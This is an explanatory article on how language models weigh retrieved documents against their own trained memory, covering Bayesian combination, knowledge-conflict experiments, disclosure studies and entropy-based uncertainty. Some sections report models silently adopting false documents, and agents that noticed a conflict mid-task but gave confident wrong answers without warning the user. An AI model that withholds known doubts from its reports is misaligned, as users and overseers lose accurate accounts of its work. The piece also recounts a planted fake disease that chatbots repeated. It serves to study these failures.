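# Separating doubt about sources from doubt about a language model's own memory

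## What is the difference between doubting a source and doubting one's memory?

A large language model learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and the model can state many facts from these weights alone. This stored knowledge is called the model's memory, or parametric knowledge. Researchers usually test it with closed-book questions, which the model answers without a document to consult. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes an early test that turned facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and recorded how high the right word ranked among the model's guesses. On one set of questions, the model BERT-large had the right answer among its top ten guesses 57.1% of the time, compared with 63.5% for a system that could look things up.

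A language model's memory has gaps, and it goes out of date because the weights don't change after training. Many systems therefore supply text, called the context, along with the question. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents for each question, and the model answers with them in its context. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) lists enterprise search, digital libraries and decision support among RAG's uses.

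When a language model is given documents, source doubt is doubt about whether a document is true and bears on the question. Memory doubt is doubt about whether the model's answer without the document would be true. Suppose someone asks whether a town finished its bridge before 1900, and the system retrieves a local history that gives the date as 1897. There is reason for source doubt because the date may be a misprint for 1907, or the history may concern a different bridge. There is reason for memory doubt if the bridge appeared once or twice in the model's training data and its "yes" without the document is little better than a guess.

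Two other problems can look like an unreliable source or a faulty memory. First, a model can misread a good document. The history may give 1897 for the start of construction and 1904 for the opening, and the model may pick the wrong year. Checking the historian's credentials won't reveal that mistake. Second, the question may be ambiguous because the town has two bridges, and then only the person who asked can clarify it. It can be hard to tell which problem has occurred. In *The Anatomy of Uncertainty in LLMs*, Taparia, Senanayake and colleagues (2026) asked the model Gemma 3 27B for Walter Matthau's first movie. It consistently answered "The Gangster", but the reference answer is "The Kentuckian". Perhaps the model lacks the fact, or perhaps "first movie" can mean a first credited role or a first appearance on screen.

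A model's confidence is the probability it attaches to its answer. Researchers read it from the model's output probabilities, estimate it from repeated answers, or ask the model for a figure. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines confidence as calibrated if a fraction *p* of the answers given with confidence *p* are correct. A model that attaches 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong.

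### A worked example

Take a yes/no question. Before any document arrives, memory favours "yes" with probability *m*. A source then also gives "yes". The source is right with probability *r*, whichever answer is true, and its mistakes have nothing to do with the model's. Only two possibilities fit what has happened. Either the answer is "yes" and the source is right, which has probability *mr*, or the answer is "no" and the source is wrong, which has probability (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*). Bayes' rule gives the probability of "yes" as the share that belongs to the former:

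*mr* / (*mr* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *r*))

Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, give the same rule for a listener who is unsure how reliable a witness is, replacing *r* with the average of the listener's estimates. The rule's effect is easier to see in odds, because the odds multiply. A probability of 0.8 is odds of 4 to 1, and 0.5 is even odds.

| Memory's probability for "yes" | Source's reliability | Source's answer | Combined probability of "yes" | Sensible next step |
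|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.8 | yes | 0.8 | Check the source |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | yes | 0.8 | Find a source |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | no | 0.5 | Report the conflict |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | either | 0.5 | Find a source, or admit ignorance |

The combined figure is a product of odds, so a reader cannot recover the separate odds from it. Memory and source at two thirds each, for example, also give 0.8. Calibration does not help, because a system could be right on exactly 80% of the questions like the top row and 80% of those like the row below it, and its confidence would be calibrated on both.

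The next steps differ because learning that the document is worthless has different effects in the two situations. When memory is at 0.5 and the source at 0.8, the confidence comes entirely from the document, so it drops from 0.8 to 0.5. When memory is at 0.8 and the source at 0.5, the confidence stays at 0.8 because the document was contributing nothing, and the answer still lacks a useful source. The advice is about where to look first, since a further independent source of reliability 0.8 that agrees would raise the confidence to 0.94 in both situations.

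The two rows at 0.5 differ in a similar way. When memory and a good source contradict each other, discrediting the source brings the confidence in "yes" back to 0.8, while discrediting the memory (it may predate a change in the facts) lowers it to 0.2. When the model is totally ignorant, neither check changes its confidence. A user who is told only "I'm not sure" cannot know that the model has two fairly good pieces of evidence that conflict. Lin and colleagues make the same practical distinction, recommending more retrieval when knowledge is missing, and comparing the sources or passing the matter to someone else when there is a conflict.

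Models don't always weigh evidence as they should. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, measured how much of a model's initial preference among answers survives when an outside message proposes one. An ideal Bayesian would give that preference a weight of 1. On arithmetic questions, nine models gave it weights between 0.20 and 0.65. At a weight of 0.4, a memory held with 0.8 confidence counts as if it were held with about 0.64. A real model's confidence of 0.8 in an answer may therefore not correctly combine the evidence from its memory and the source.

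If the final figure cannot separate the two doubts, researchers need other evidence. They can vary the documents and measure the model's answers. They can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property from the model's activations (the values it computes on the way to an answer). They can also ask the model to state whether its answer came from the document or from its memory (a source report), or how unsure it is and why (a doubt report).

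### What the independence assumption leaves out

The formula treats the source as independent of the model's memory. Often it isn't, because models train on much the same web that search engines retrieve from. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) compares retrieval from documents that were not in a model's training data with retrieval from documents that were. For models of 728 million to 3 billion parameters, the training documents gave 72–92% of the median benefit of new ones. Seeing a text again helps a model answer, but it adds no independent evidence that the text is correct. If a memory held with 0.8 confidence comes entirely from the document now retrieved, their agreement should leave the confidence at 0.8, but the formula raises it to 0.94.

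Most real cases lie between full independence and pure copying. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated exact values for such cases, using sources that each send three reports, with each report right 65% of the time. As the dependence between the reports rises from 0 (separate errors) through 0.3 and 0.6 to 1 (copies), three agreeing reports count as 3.000, 1.702, 1.274 and 1.000 independent ones. Starting from even odds, they justify a confidence of 0.86, 0.74, 0.69 and 0.65 respectively, even though the reports look the same on the page. Telling a model to count each source once can also cause errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed that instruction almost exactly, and when the reports did err separately, it raised the mean squared distance between the models' answers and the correct probability by 0.044.

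One falsehood can spread until it seems to have several independent sources. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition called bixonimania and planted it in blog posts and in preprints, stating in the methods section that the whole paper was made up. She recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that chatbots began suggesting the condition after ruling out more likely ones, and that a peer-reviewed article cited it as real. If a model trained on the blog posts and then retrieved the article, its memory and its source would agree because both came from the same invention.

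A source and a model can also make the same error without having learned it from a common text. Kawada and Kellis give the example of a calculator that returns 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. The model might well make the same mistake by itself. Their version of Bayes' rule accounts for how a source's errors are spread over the possible wrong answers. If the calculator is right 80% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over a hundred wrong values, a reading of 137 should multiply the odds of 137 against 127 by 400. If it is equally accurate but all its errors come out as 137, the reading should multiply those odds by 4. In their experiments, source errors that matched the model's own characteristic errors did more damage than random errors at the same rate.

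Another simplification is that *r*, the source's reliability, stays fixed. Merdes and colleagues start from the observation that a surprising report should change a listener's trust in the speaker as well as the belief at issue, unless the listener knows the speaker's reliability from elsewhere. Suppose a source is equally likely to be right 95% of the time or 65% of the time, an average of 0.80. By their rule, its expected reliability falls to about 0.76 if it contradicts a memory held with 0.8 confidence, and rises to about 0.82 if it agrees. When the memory is false, a truthful document is therefore judged less reliable for contradicting it. The two doubts have distinct definitions, but without outside information, the estimate of one depends on the other.

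### Support, use and truth

A document supports a statement if the statement follows from it, which a reader can check by comparing the two. A model used a document if the document causally affected the answer. Reading can't establish this, so someone has to alter or remove the document and see what happens to the answer. Support and use can each occur without the other. A model may answer from memory without using a supporting document in its context, or it may take the year 1897 from a sentence about the start of the works and use it to answer a question about something else, which the document does not support. Citation faithfulness requires that the cited document supports the statement and that the model used it to produce the statement.

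*RePCS* (2025) expresses a model's use of retrieved documents as a number η between 0 and 1. It treats the model's distribution over answers with documents present as a mixture, (1 − η) times the memory-only distribution plus η times the distribution the model would have if it attended to the documents alone. At η = 0 retrieval has no effect, and at η = 1 the documents override memory completely. If memory and documents favour the same answers to the same degree, the two distributions coincide and every value of η fits equally well. Outputs therefore provide the least evidence of how much the model used the documents when memory and documents agree, which is also when an answer looks best supported.

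Models can also use information they have judged to be wrong. In Kawada and Kellis's logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it went on to adopt it 93–100% of the time.

An output can be faithful to a document without being true. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) defines a hallucination as an output that deviates from real-world facts or from the given input, and these two criteria can conflict. If the local history misprints 1907 as 1897, a model that repeats 1897 is faithful to the document but wrong, while a model that correctly answers 1907 from memory has hallucinated under the second criterion because its answer deviates from the input.

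### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

Source doubt and memory doubt may seem to match an older division in statistics, between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is irreducible variation. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the standard example of a fair coin toss, which no further training or context lets a model predict with better than 50% accuracy. In question answering, *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) counts ambiguity as aleatoric, since a model that knows the answer may still give several valid responses to an unclear question.

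The mathematical version of the distinction uses many models that all fit the training data. Lin and colleagues write the total uncertainty as the sum of two terms. The aleatoric term is the average spread of answers within each model, usually measured by entropy, and the epistemic term is how much the answers differ between models. A deployed language model is a single set of weights, so there are no other models to compare it with. Applied literally, the formula then assigns all its uncertainty to the aleatoric term, including uncertainty that comes from the model's lack of knowledge.

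Even with many models to compare, the division would not separate source doubt from memory doubt. It sorts uncertainty by whether more information would help, whereas these doubts differ in which input may be wrong. A weak memory of the bridge is an epistemic problem, and so is a possible misprint in the local history, since the town archive could settle it. If the history is misprinted and all the imagined models accept it, they will agree on the wrong year and the epistemic term will be zero.

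The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the analysis. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) uses the coin example to show this. If the coin's full physical state is known, the toss becomes predictable to some extent, and uncertainty that was aleatoric becomes epistemic. Two contradictory documents are a similar case, since more training won't make them agree but another search might show which is right. *Position* (2025) calls the dichotomy unhelpful for building language-model agents.

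Taparia and colleagues distinguish three origins of uncertainty, each with its own remedy. The remedy for ambiguous input is a clarifying question, and the remedy for a gap in knowledge is retrieval. When the uncertainty comes from randomness in how the model picks its words, the remedy is a different sampling method. For example, Gemma 3 27B correctly names John Astin as the voice of a cartoon Gomez Addams when it always takes the most likely word, but sometimes names Ted Cassidy when it samples at random. The scheme goes some way toward a useful diagnosis, but their questions came without documents, and it has no category for a false document.

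### Three kinds of knowledge conflict

Doubt comes in degrees and doesn't require a contradiction, whereas a knowledge conflict is a contradiction between two claims. Researchers classify these conflicts by where each claim comes from.

- **Between context and memory.** The document gives one answer and the closed-book answer is another. *Conflicts in Texts* names updated information as a common cause, with the world having changed since training. The conflict alone does not show which side is wrong, so it is a reason for both doubts at once.
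- **Between documents.** Here at least one source may be false, but need not be. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) distinguishes six types: misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity. Two population figures from different years can both be correct, and a reader who notices the dates has no reason left to doubt either document.
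- **Within memory.** The model gives different answers to similar questions, which *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) traces mainly to conflicting information in the training data. This is a reason for memory doubt even if no document ever arrives.

A single question can involve all three. It is less clear how often any of them arises in ordinary use, and the experiments may give a false impression. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (Augenstein, 2025) describes a comparison between artificial test sets and DRUID, a collection of real claims with evidence retrieved from the web. Conflicts between context and memory were rare in the retrieved material, and the artificial sets exaggerated how often models resist the information in a document.

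## What do models do, and say, when a document contradicts their memory?

When a document contradicts a model's memory, the model may give the document's answer, the answer it gives without the document (its closed-book answer), or something else. It may or may not tell the user about the contradiction. Most experiments on knowledge conflict have measured only which answer a model gives. The experimenter records the closed-book answer, supplies a document with a different one, and asks the question again.

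### Swapped names and fluent passages

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, trained T5, a language model, to answer questions from retrieved passages. To create conflicts with the model's memory, they took passages that contained the right answer and replaced every mention of it with another name. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the US fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

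The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the original passage. If the model gave the original answer for a fraction *o* of the altered passages and the substitute for a fraction *s*, its memorization ratio was

*o* / (*o* + *s*)

The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 1.5% on new questions whose answers did not appear there. On questions with familiar answers, it rose from under 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. The ratio ignores third answers, which were common. After reading an altered passage in which "El Pollo Loco" meant "Chile", the model translated the name as "the oiled bird". (It means "the crazy chicken".)

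Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, reached the opposite conclusion. Eight models answered questions closed-book, and each wrote a passage supporting its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a fluent passage supporting a different answer. The researchers kept a question only if the model repeated its answer after reading its own passage, which removed the least stable memories. On PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and creative works, the models usually adopted the new answer. When given two passages opposing their original answer and none supporting it, GPT-4 had a memorization ratio of 8.9% and ChatGPT 3.7%.

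Xie and colleagues also tried name swapping on the same models, which then tended to keep their closed-book answers. The type of document therefore matters even when the model stays the same. Swapping leaves traces of the original. If "London" replaces "Washington D.C." in a sentence about the US capital and its Washington Monument, the rest of the sentence still points to Washington. The fluent passages were more coherent, but they also supplied extra evidence. One that made Néma the capital of the Kingdom of France mentioned an official government website and a royal palace. The comparison doesn't show how much of the change came from coherence and how much from the extra evidence.

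Training also contributed to the difference. Longpre and colleagues trained T5 on the passage the search component ranked first, which often lacked the answer. The worse the retrieval during training, the more the model later relied on memory. When they added altered passages to the training data, the ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6%. A model can evidently learn to use or ignore its context in general, so it may answer from memory without having assessed the particular document.

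The models in Xie and colleagues' experiment changed their answers less often when they also saw a passage supporting their original answer. GPT-4's ratio was 65.4% with one passage on each side and 75.4% with two on each. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but some preference for memory is reasonable here, because two independent, equally reliable sources that disagree cancel out. However, Bayes' rule doesn't justify a stronger preference when each side gains a passage, or explain the effect of order. Llama 2 7B's ratio was 33.3% when the supporting passage came first and 82.8% when it came second.

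### The three-regimes account

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, argues that earlier experiments seem to contradict each other because they put models in different situations, or regimes:

- In regime 1, the model sees a single document and a question. The quality of the document matters most, especially its coherence.
- In regime 2, the model's own answer is also in play, either because the model has already stated it or because another document supports it. The strength of the memory matters most.
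- In regime 3, the instructions say which source to use, and they matter most.

To test this, Jeripity Venkata gave five models 450 PopQA questions. The "document" was a single sentence stating a wrong answer, such as the wrong director for a film. Jeripity Venkata used Wikipedia page views for each question's subject as a measure of memory strength, assuming that models see more about popular subjects in training. The table shows how often each model followed the document. "Obscure" questions are the third with the fewest page views, and "famous" questions are the third with the most. The last column comes from a separate test on 100 questions.

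| Model | Document alone, obscure | Document alone, famous | After stating its answer, obscure | After stating its answer, famous | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
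| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

The evidence for regime 1 is indirect, because Jeripity Venkata used one kind of sentence throughout and did not vary its coherence. This part of the account therefore rests on the earlier studies. The near-perfect rates do show that a short assertion with no supporting argument can change a model's answer.

In regime 2, strength of memory predicts only moderately whether a model follows the document. Four models followed the document 21 to 31 percentage points less often on famous questions than on obscure ones, while the drop for Gemini was 1.5 points. Even on famous questions, four of the five models followed the document more than half the time. Page views are an imperfect measure of what a model knows. The models' closed-book accuracy was only 40–62%, so the memory that a document contradicted was often wrong.

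Some of the wrong answers were also absurd. One sentence named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of the American politician Rand Paul. A model might reject that sentence without knowing who the father is. Jeripity Venkata repeated the analysis after removing 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the document even in regime 1. The association between popularity and Llama's choice fell from 0.34 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, but remained statistically significant.

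The wording of the conflict also had a large effect. When a single message restated GPT-5.5's earlier answer and then contradicted it, the model followed the document 98.2% of the time. When the earlier answer appeared as a separate turn in the conversation, the model followed the document 84.0% of the time. Jeripity Venkata concludes that only the second arrangement creates real competition between memory and document. However, only the second prompt included a statement that a new source disagreed, which may account for some of the difference.

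Instructions had the largest effect on most models. When the prompt told them to answer only from the document, all five followed the document almost every time. When it told them to use their own knowledge, Claude, GPT-5.5 and Gemini followed the document only 6–12% of the time. That prompt also warned that the document might contain errors, so it gave the models a reason to doubt the document as well as a rule about which source to use. DeepSeek was an exception, following the document 70.8% of the time under this instruction but 53.4% of the time after stating its own answer.

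According to the account, many agreeing documents will also overwhelm a model's memory, so that regime 2 turns back into regime 1. The evidence for this is mixed. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) still found memorization of 2–15% after altering every document. The three regimes are useful for sorting experiments and explain why results from one prompt do not carry over to another, but they don't reduce the choice to one variable per situation.

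### Facts that change or are disputed

Page views indicate how often a fact is likely to have appeared in a model's training data. But a memory may also be unstable because that data contained several answers. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared three types of fact. Static facts had no edits in Wikidata, an open database, and temporal facts had more than one. Disputable facts came from Wikipedia's controversial articles, where one editor had replaced a word and another had changed it back. The researchers filtered out likely vandalism and synonyms.

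They then measured how far a document shifted the answers of three models with about 7 billion parameters each. They sampled several answers without the document and several with it, and grouped answers that had the same meaning. With *R* groups before the document and *U* groups after it, their coherent persuasion score is

(1 / *RU*) × the sum of KL(*p*ᵣ, *p*ᵤ) over every pair of a "before" group *r* and an "after" group *u*

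Here *p* is the average of the model's word probabilities within a group. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical.

Marjanović and colleagues found that documents shifted models' answers most on static facts, though one might expect more influence on facts that change, since the model's memory of them is less settled. Augenstein, a co-author, calls it counter-intuitive that models are easily persuaded about facts that never change, while retrieval is least effective for the facts that most need updating. Changeability is a weak predictor, though. Jeripity Venkata quotes a correlation of −0.27 between a fact's changeability and the document's influence, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation. The correlation was −0.10 for popularity and almost zero for semantic entropy, a measure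 of how widely a model's sampled answers differ in meaning.

A low persuasion score does not always mean that the model resisted the document. If a model always answers A without the document and always answers B with it, the score is the full divergence between A and B. If the model already gave both A and B without the document, one of the two pairs of answers being compared (B without the document and B with it) is nearly identical. The score is then about half as large, even though the model still answers B every time it sees the document. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score that also accounts for direction, by measuring how far a document moves the distribution of answers towards a chosen target.

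Jeripity Venkata did not find the same effect of changeability in PopQA. The number of Wikidata edits was unrelated to popularity and did not help predict which answer a model chose. That may be because PopQA mostly asks about settled facts, such as who directed a film, and because the count covered edits to the subject's whole entry. Whether popularity or changeability is the better predictor probably depends on the questions.

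A single number may not be enough to describe the strength of a model's memory. *KScope* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three possible answers. A model that gives them with probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10 has two leading answers, while one with probabilities 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 has only one, yet both distributions have an entropy of about 1.37 bits. *KScope* therefore samples 100 answers per question and classifies the memory by how many leading answers it has and whether the right one is among them. In tests of nine models, the features of a document that corrected a consistently wrong memory differed from those that helped when the memory was divided between answers.

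### Following a document without trusting it

These experiments are good evidence that models use the document, because adding it changed their answers. They are much weaker evidence that the models treat the document as true. Xie and colleagues instructed their models to answer from the evidence supplied, and a model can do that even with a document it would call false. In an even clearer example from Nguyen and colleagues, the context tells the model to pretend that the official language of Austria is Tagalog. A model that then answers "Tagalog" has followed an instruction, and its answer doesn't show what it would state as fact.

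Keeping the closed-book answer is equally ambiguous. The model may have grounds to doubt the document, or it may have learned in training to pay little attention to documents in general. An experimenter could tell these apart by keeping the claim the same and varying only the evidence about the source's reliability. How often the model keeps its answer should change with that evidence if it doubts the source, but not if it is following a fixed habit.

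In Jeripity Venkata's results, GPT-5.5 followed the same sentence, next to the same question, every time under one request and only 6.1% of the time under another. It's more plausible that the model was reporting what the document states in one case and what is true in the other than that its trust in the sentence changed. Many real prompts don't specify which of these the user wants.

Other researchers look for evidence in attention heads (model components that carry information between words) or in confidence ratings. A simpler approach is to check whether the model tells the user that anything is wrong.

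### Do models disclose the conflict?

Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, tested disclosure in GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They started with 150 difficult multiple-choice questions in health, psychology and economics. A language model judged that 142 of these had a wrong option that could pass for the truth. The researchers then kept the 86 that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document. A model that accepts the document's claim on one of these questions could therefore have answered correctly without it.

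For each question, another model wrote a passage arguing for the wrong option, without being told that it was wrong. The researchers rewrote each passage as a casual social-media post, an encyclopaedia-style article with citations, and a formal research paper. They also prepared matching documents that argued for the correct answer.

One question concerns a young man with a stab wound to the chest, very low blood pressure, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. The right treatment is to drain the sac around his heart, but the false documents recommend draining the space around his lungs. The user wants help using the document to expand personal study notes in the low-stakes version of the task, and to update an emergency department's treatment protocol in the high-stakes version.

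A judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, gave each response up to six yes/no labels:

| Label | Condition for "yes" | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The model produces the requested text | Always |
| Conflict detection | It points out a tension between its prior knowledge and the document's central claim | Always |
| Alternative | It offers a concrete alternative | After a refusal |
| Correction | It states that the central claim should change and offers a better-supported account | After compliance |
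| Attribution | A reader can tell the document's claims from the model's own | After compliance |
| Reader agency | A reader has enough information to check or contest the central claim | After compliance |

The scheme separates disclosure from the choice of answer, so a model can comply and warn the user in the same response. But the conflict label doesn't distinguish source doubt from memory doubt. "This contradicts what I know, so the document may be wrong" and "this contradicts what I know, so my knowledge may be out of date" would both get it. The correction label comes closer to measuring source doubt, because it requires the model to reject the document's claim.

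#### Multiple-choice answers

In a preliminary experiment, the models read a false document and a multiple-choice question, wrote a justification of two to four sentences, and chose an option. Luo and colleagues used the encyclopaedia-style articles along with items from two older test sets, ConflictQA and FaithEval. The models had again answered every item correctly without the document.

Across the new questions and the older test sets, only about a third of the responses flagged the conflict, although every prompt contained one. The models chose the document's answer most of the time on every set except FaithEval, whose false claims are more obvious. The psychology documents misled the models most often, and the models flagged conflicts with them least often. GPT-5.4 flagged conflicts more often than the other four models.

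Luo and colleagues describe two ways in which a model can go wrong. In silent adoption, which was more common, the model gives the document's answer without mentioning a conflict. In flagged adoption, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, it mentions the conflict but still gives the document's answer. The researchers regard flagged adoption as a failure to resolve a conflict that the model has detected. That is fair if the user wants the truth, but the prompt did not specify whether to answer from the document. Either way, flagged adoption is much less harmful than silent adoption, because the warning gives the user a reason to check.

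In every model, responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer. This does not show that flagging causes a model to keep the correct answer, because an obviously false document could make both more likely.

"Silent" refers only to the justification that the user sees. Some models also generate a reasoning trace before they answer, and chat interfaces often hide it. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek flagged the conflict considerably more often in this trace than in the justification, so some of their silent adoptions involved a conflict that they had already flagged in the trace. The four-sentence limit may have encouraged the omission, but the effect on the user is the same. Claude, by contrast, flagged far more conflicts in its justifications than in its reasoning.

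#### Realistic tasks

The main experiment used the requests for help with notes, protocols and similar texts. Luo and colleagues expected a risk-sensitive model to comply less and flag more when the stakes were higher, the subject was riskier or the document looked more authoritative. None of the five models did so in every comparison. Only Claude and GPT-5.4 complied less often at high stakes, and the rate of flagging was similar at high and low stakes. Claude tended to refuse, while GPT-5.4 tended to comply and correct the error.

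Whether models should be more cautious with authoritative documents is debatable. Caution makes sense because a false research paper can do more harm than a false social-media post. But if research papers are generally more reliable, a reader should have less source doubt about one. The models' behaviour was less useful than either view would recommend. As the documents became more formal, the models became less clear about which claims came from the document and which were their own.

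The five models rated the plausibility of the encyclopaedia-style documents from 0 (impossible) to 3 (already in agreement with established knowledge), and the researchers averaged the ratings. The flagging rate fell from nearly 100% for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible, so users get the fewest warnings about the errors they are least likely to catch themselves. Over the same range, compliance rose from about 80% to nearly 100%, almost entirely because Claude complied more often.

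This result partly reflects the models' failure to recognise false documents, which they must do before they can warn about them. A rating of 3 means that, when asked directly, the models mostly failed to identify the document as false, even though they had all answered the underlying question correctly. In some cases, though, a model rated a document as fully plausible but still raised a conflict when it had to use the document in a task. Asking a model directly whether a document is true can therefore give a different impression of its doubt about the source than giving it a task that uses the document.

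When the documents argued for the correct answer, models complied with requests much more often and flagged far fewer conflicts, so they were not adding warnings to everything. Luo and colleagues take the few conflicts that models did flag as a sign that the generated texts may contain other false or imprecise details.

### Agents that find the contradiction themselves

In these experiments, the false document comes with the question. An agent, a language model with software that lets it search and use other tools over many steps, may instead find the contradiction halfway through its work. Sun, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate but Not Humble*, studied five combinations of model and agent software. Some of their tasks supplied contradictory passages at the start. For the others, they took questions from three sets of difficult research questions, GAIA, MoNaCo and BrowseComp,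 choosing those on which the model gave a wrong closed-book answer and stood by it when asked again. In these tasks the error is in the model's memory, rather than in the document as in Luo and colleagues' experiments.

The researchers scored three behaviours. Identify measures whether the agent recognises a specific conflict or gap before its final message. It is an F1 score, which is high only if the agent recognises most of the real conflicts and raises few false alarms on comparison questions. Solve is the share of recognised gaps after which the agent makes a further search or other tool call, without repeating an earlier one, and then finishes properly. Escalate is the share of wrong answers to conflict questions in which the final message tells the user about a specific uncertainty:

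Escalate = wrong answers with a specific warning / all wrong answers

On BrowseComp, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 90.0% on Identify and 0.0% on Escalate, meaning that it recognised nearly all the conflicts during its work but included no qualifying warning in any of its wrong final answers. Nemotron answered only 8.3% of these questions correctly, compared with 55.2% for Claude Code, but it warned the user in 41.0% of its wrong answers. Across all the agents and question sets, Escalate fell from about 38% where accuracy was low to under 10% where accuracy was high.

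The trend is based on few combinations, and some of the rates come from very few answers. For example, Claude Code's Escalate score of 50% on GAIA appears to be one warning in two wrong answers. The scoring is also strict, since neither a name or number on its own nor a general remark such as "I'm not certain" counts as a warning. These rules are sensible for measuring whether a user learns about a particular conflict, but they make terse agents look worse.

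The labels are somewhat uncertain. Sun and colleagues used GPT-5 as the judge and compared it with three human annotators on a sample weighted towards difficult cases. The judge agreed with the majority of annotators on 70% of the Identify labels and 72% of the Escalate labels, while the annotators agreed with one another on 76% and 85%. Two other judge models were stricter than GPT-5, so the choice of GPT-5 as judge does not explain the lack of warnings.

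Sun and colleagues suggest that training and benchmarks may discourage warnings, since a confident guess can earn credit and an admission of uncertainty usually can't. To test whether a prompt could produce more warnings, they added an instruction to consider other readings of the evidence, name any conflict, and mention remaining uncertainty in the final answer. On MoNaCo, Escalate rose from 1.6% to 60.7% for GPT-5 and from 13.9% to 60.8% for Claude Code. The models could therefore disclose much more than they did by default.

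Accuracy often fell at the same time. GPT-5's dropped from 30.1% to 23.2% on MoNaCo, although the researchers did not test whether the difference between the two prompts was statistically significant. The instruction also did not work everywhere. Claude Code's Escalate score rose only from 0.0% to 3.9% on BrowseComp, where it had recognised conflicts most reliably.

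## Why does a single confidence score fail once documents are supplied?

If a model doesn't warn its user about a false document, the software around it could still measure how unsure the model is and flag doubtful answers. Many measures of uncertainty use entropy, which is zero when one answer is certain and grows as the probability spreads over more answers. Researchers designed most of these measures for closed-book questions, which a model answers from memory.

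### Predictive and semantic entropy

For an input *x*, the predictive entropy is

PE(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*s* | *x*) ln *p*(*s* | *x*)

where the sum runs over every text *s* that the model could give as its answer. "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as different texts, so a model that is sure of a fact can still have a high predictive entropy. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, therefore group the answers by meaning. The probability of a meaning *c* is the sum of the probabilities of all the texts that express it, and semantic entropy is

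SE(*x*) = −Σ *p*(*c* | *x*) ln *p*(*c* | *x*)

Suppose a model gives the capital of France as "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. Its predictive entropy is 0.94. Grouping answers with the same meaning leaves two groups, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, so the semantic entropy is 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", all three answers would have different meanings and both entropies would be 0.94.

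No one can list every possible answer, so the method estimates the entropy from a sample. A smaller model compares the sampled answers and puts two in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question.

Semantic entropy can only detect errors that vary from sample to sample. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, present it as a test for "confabulations", which are arbitrary wrong answers. It does poorly on consistent errors. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that it had an AUROC of 0.58 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

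### How a document lowers the score

A document can make a model's errors consistent. Suppose a town's bridge opened in 1907. A model asked for the year ten times without a document answers 1907 five times, 1905 three times and 1899 twice, which gives a semantic entropy of 1.03. Given a local history that misprints the year as 1897, it answers 1897 nine times and 1907 once, and the entropy drops to 0.33. With a correct copy, it might answer 1907 nine times and 1897 once, which would also give an entropy of 0.33. Entropy depends on how the probability is divided among the answers, so it is the same whether the right or the wrong answer gets the larger share.

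Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, explains why drawing more samples may not help. The probability of a response *r* to a question *q* is an average over the contexts *c* that the search might return:

*p*(*r* | *q*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *q*, *c*) *p*(*c* | *q*)

If the search returns the same context every time, all the samples share its errors. In one example, the question is which pharaoh is honoured by the temple in front of the Osireion, an ancient Egyptian monument. The correct answer is Seti I, but the search returns material about Ramesses II, whose temple is nearby, and all five sampled answers are "Ramesses II".

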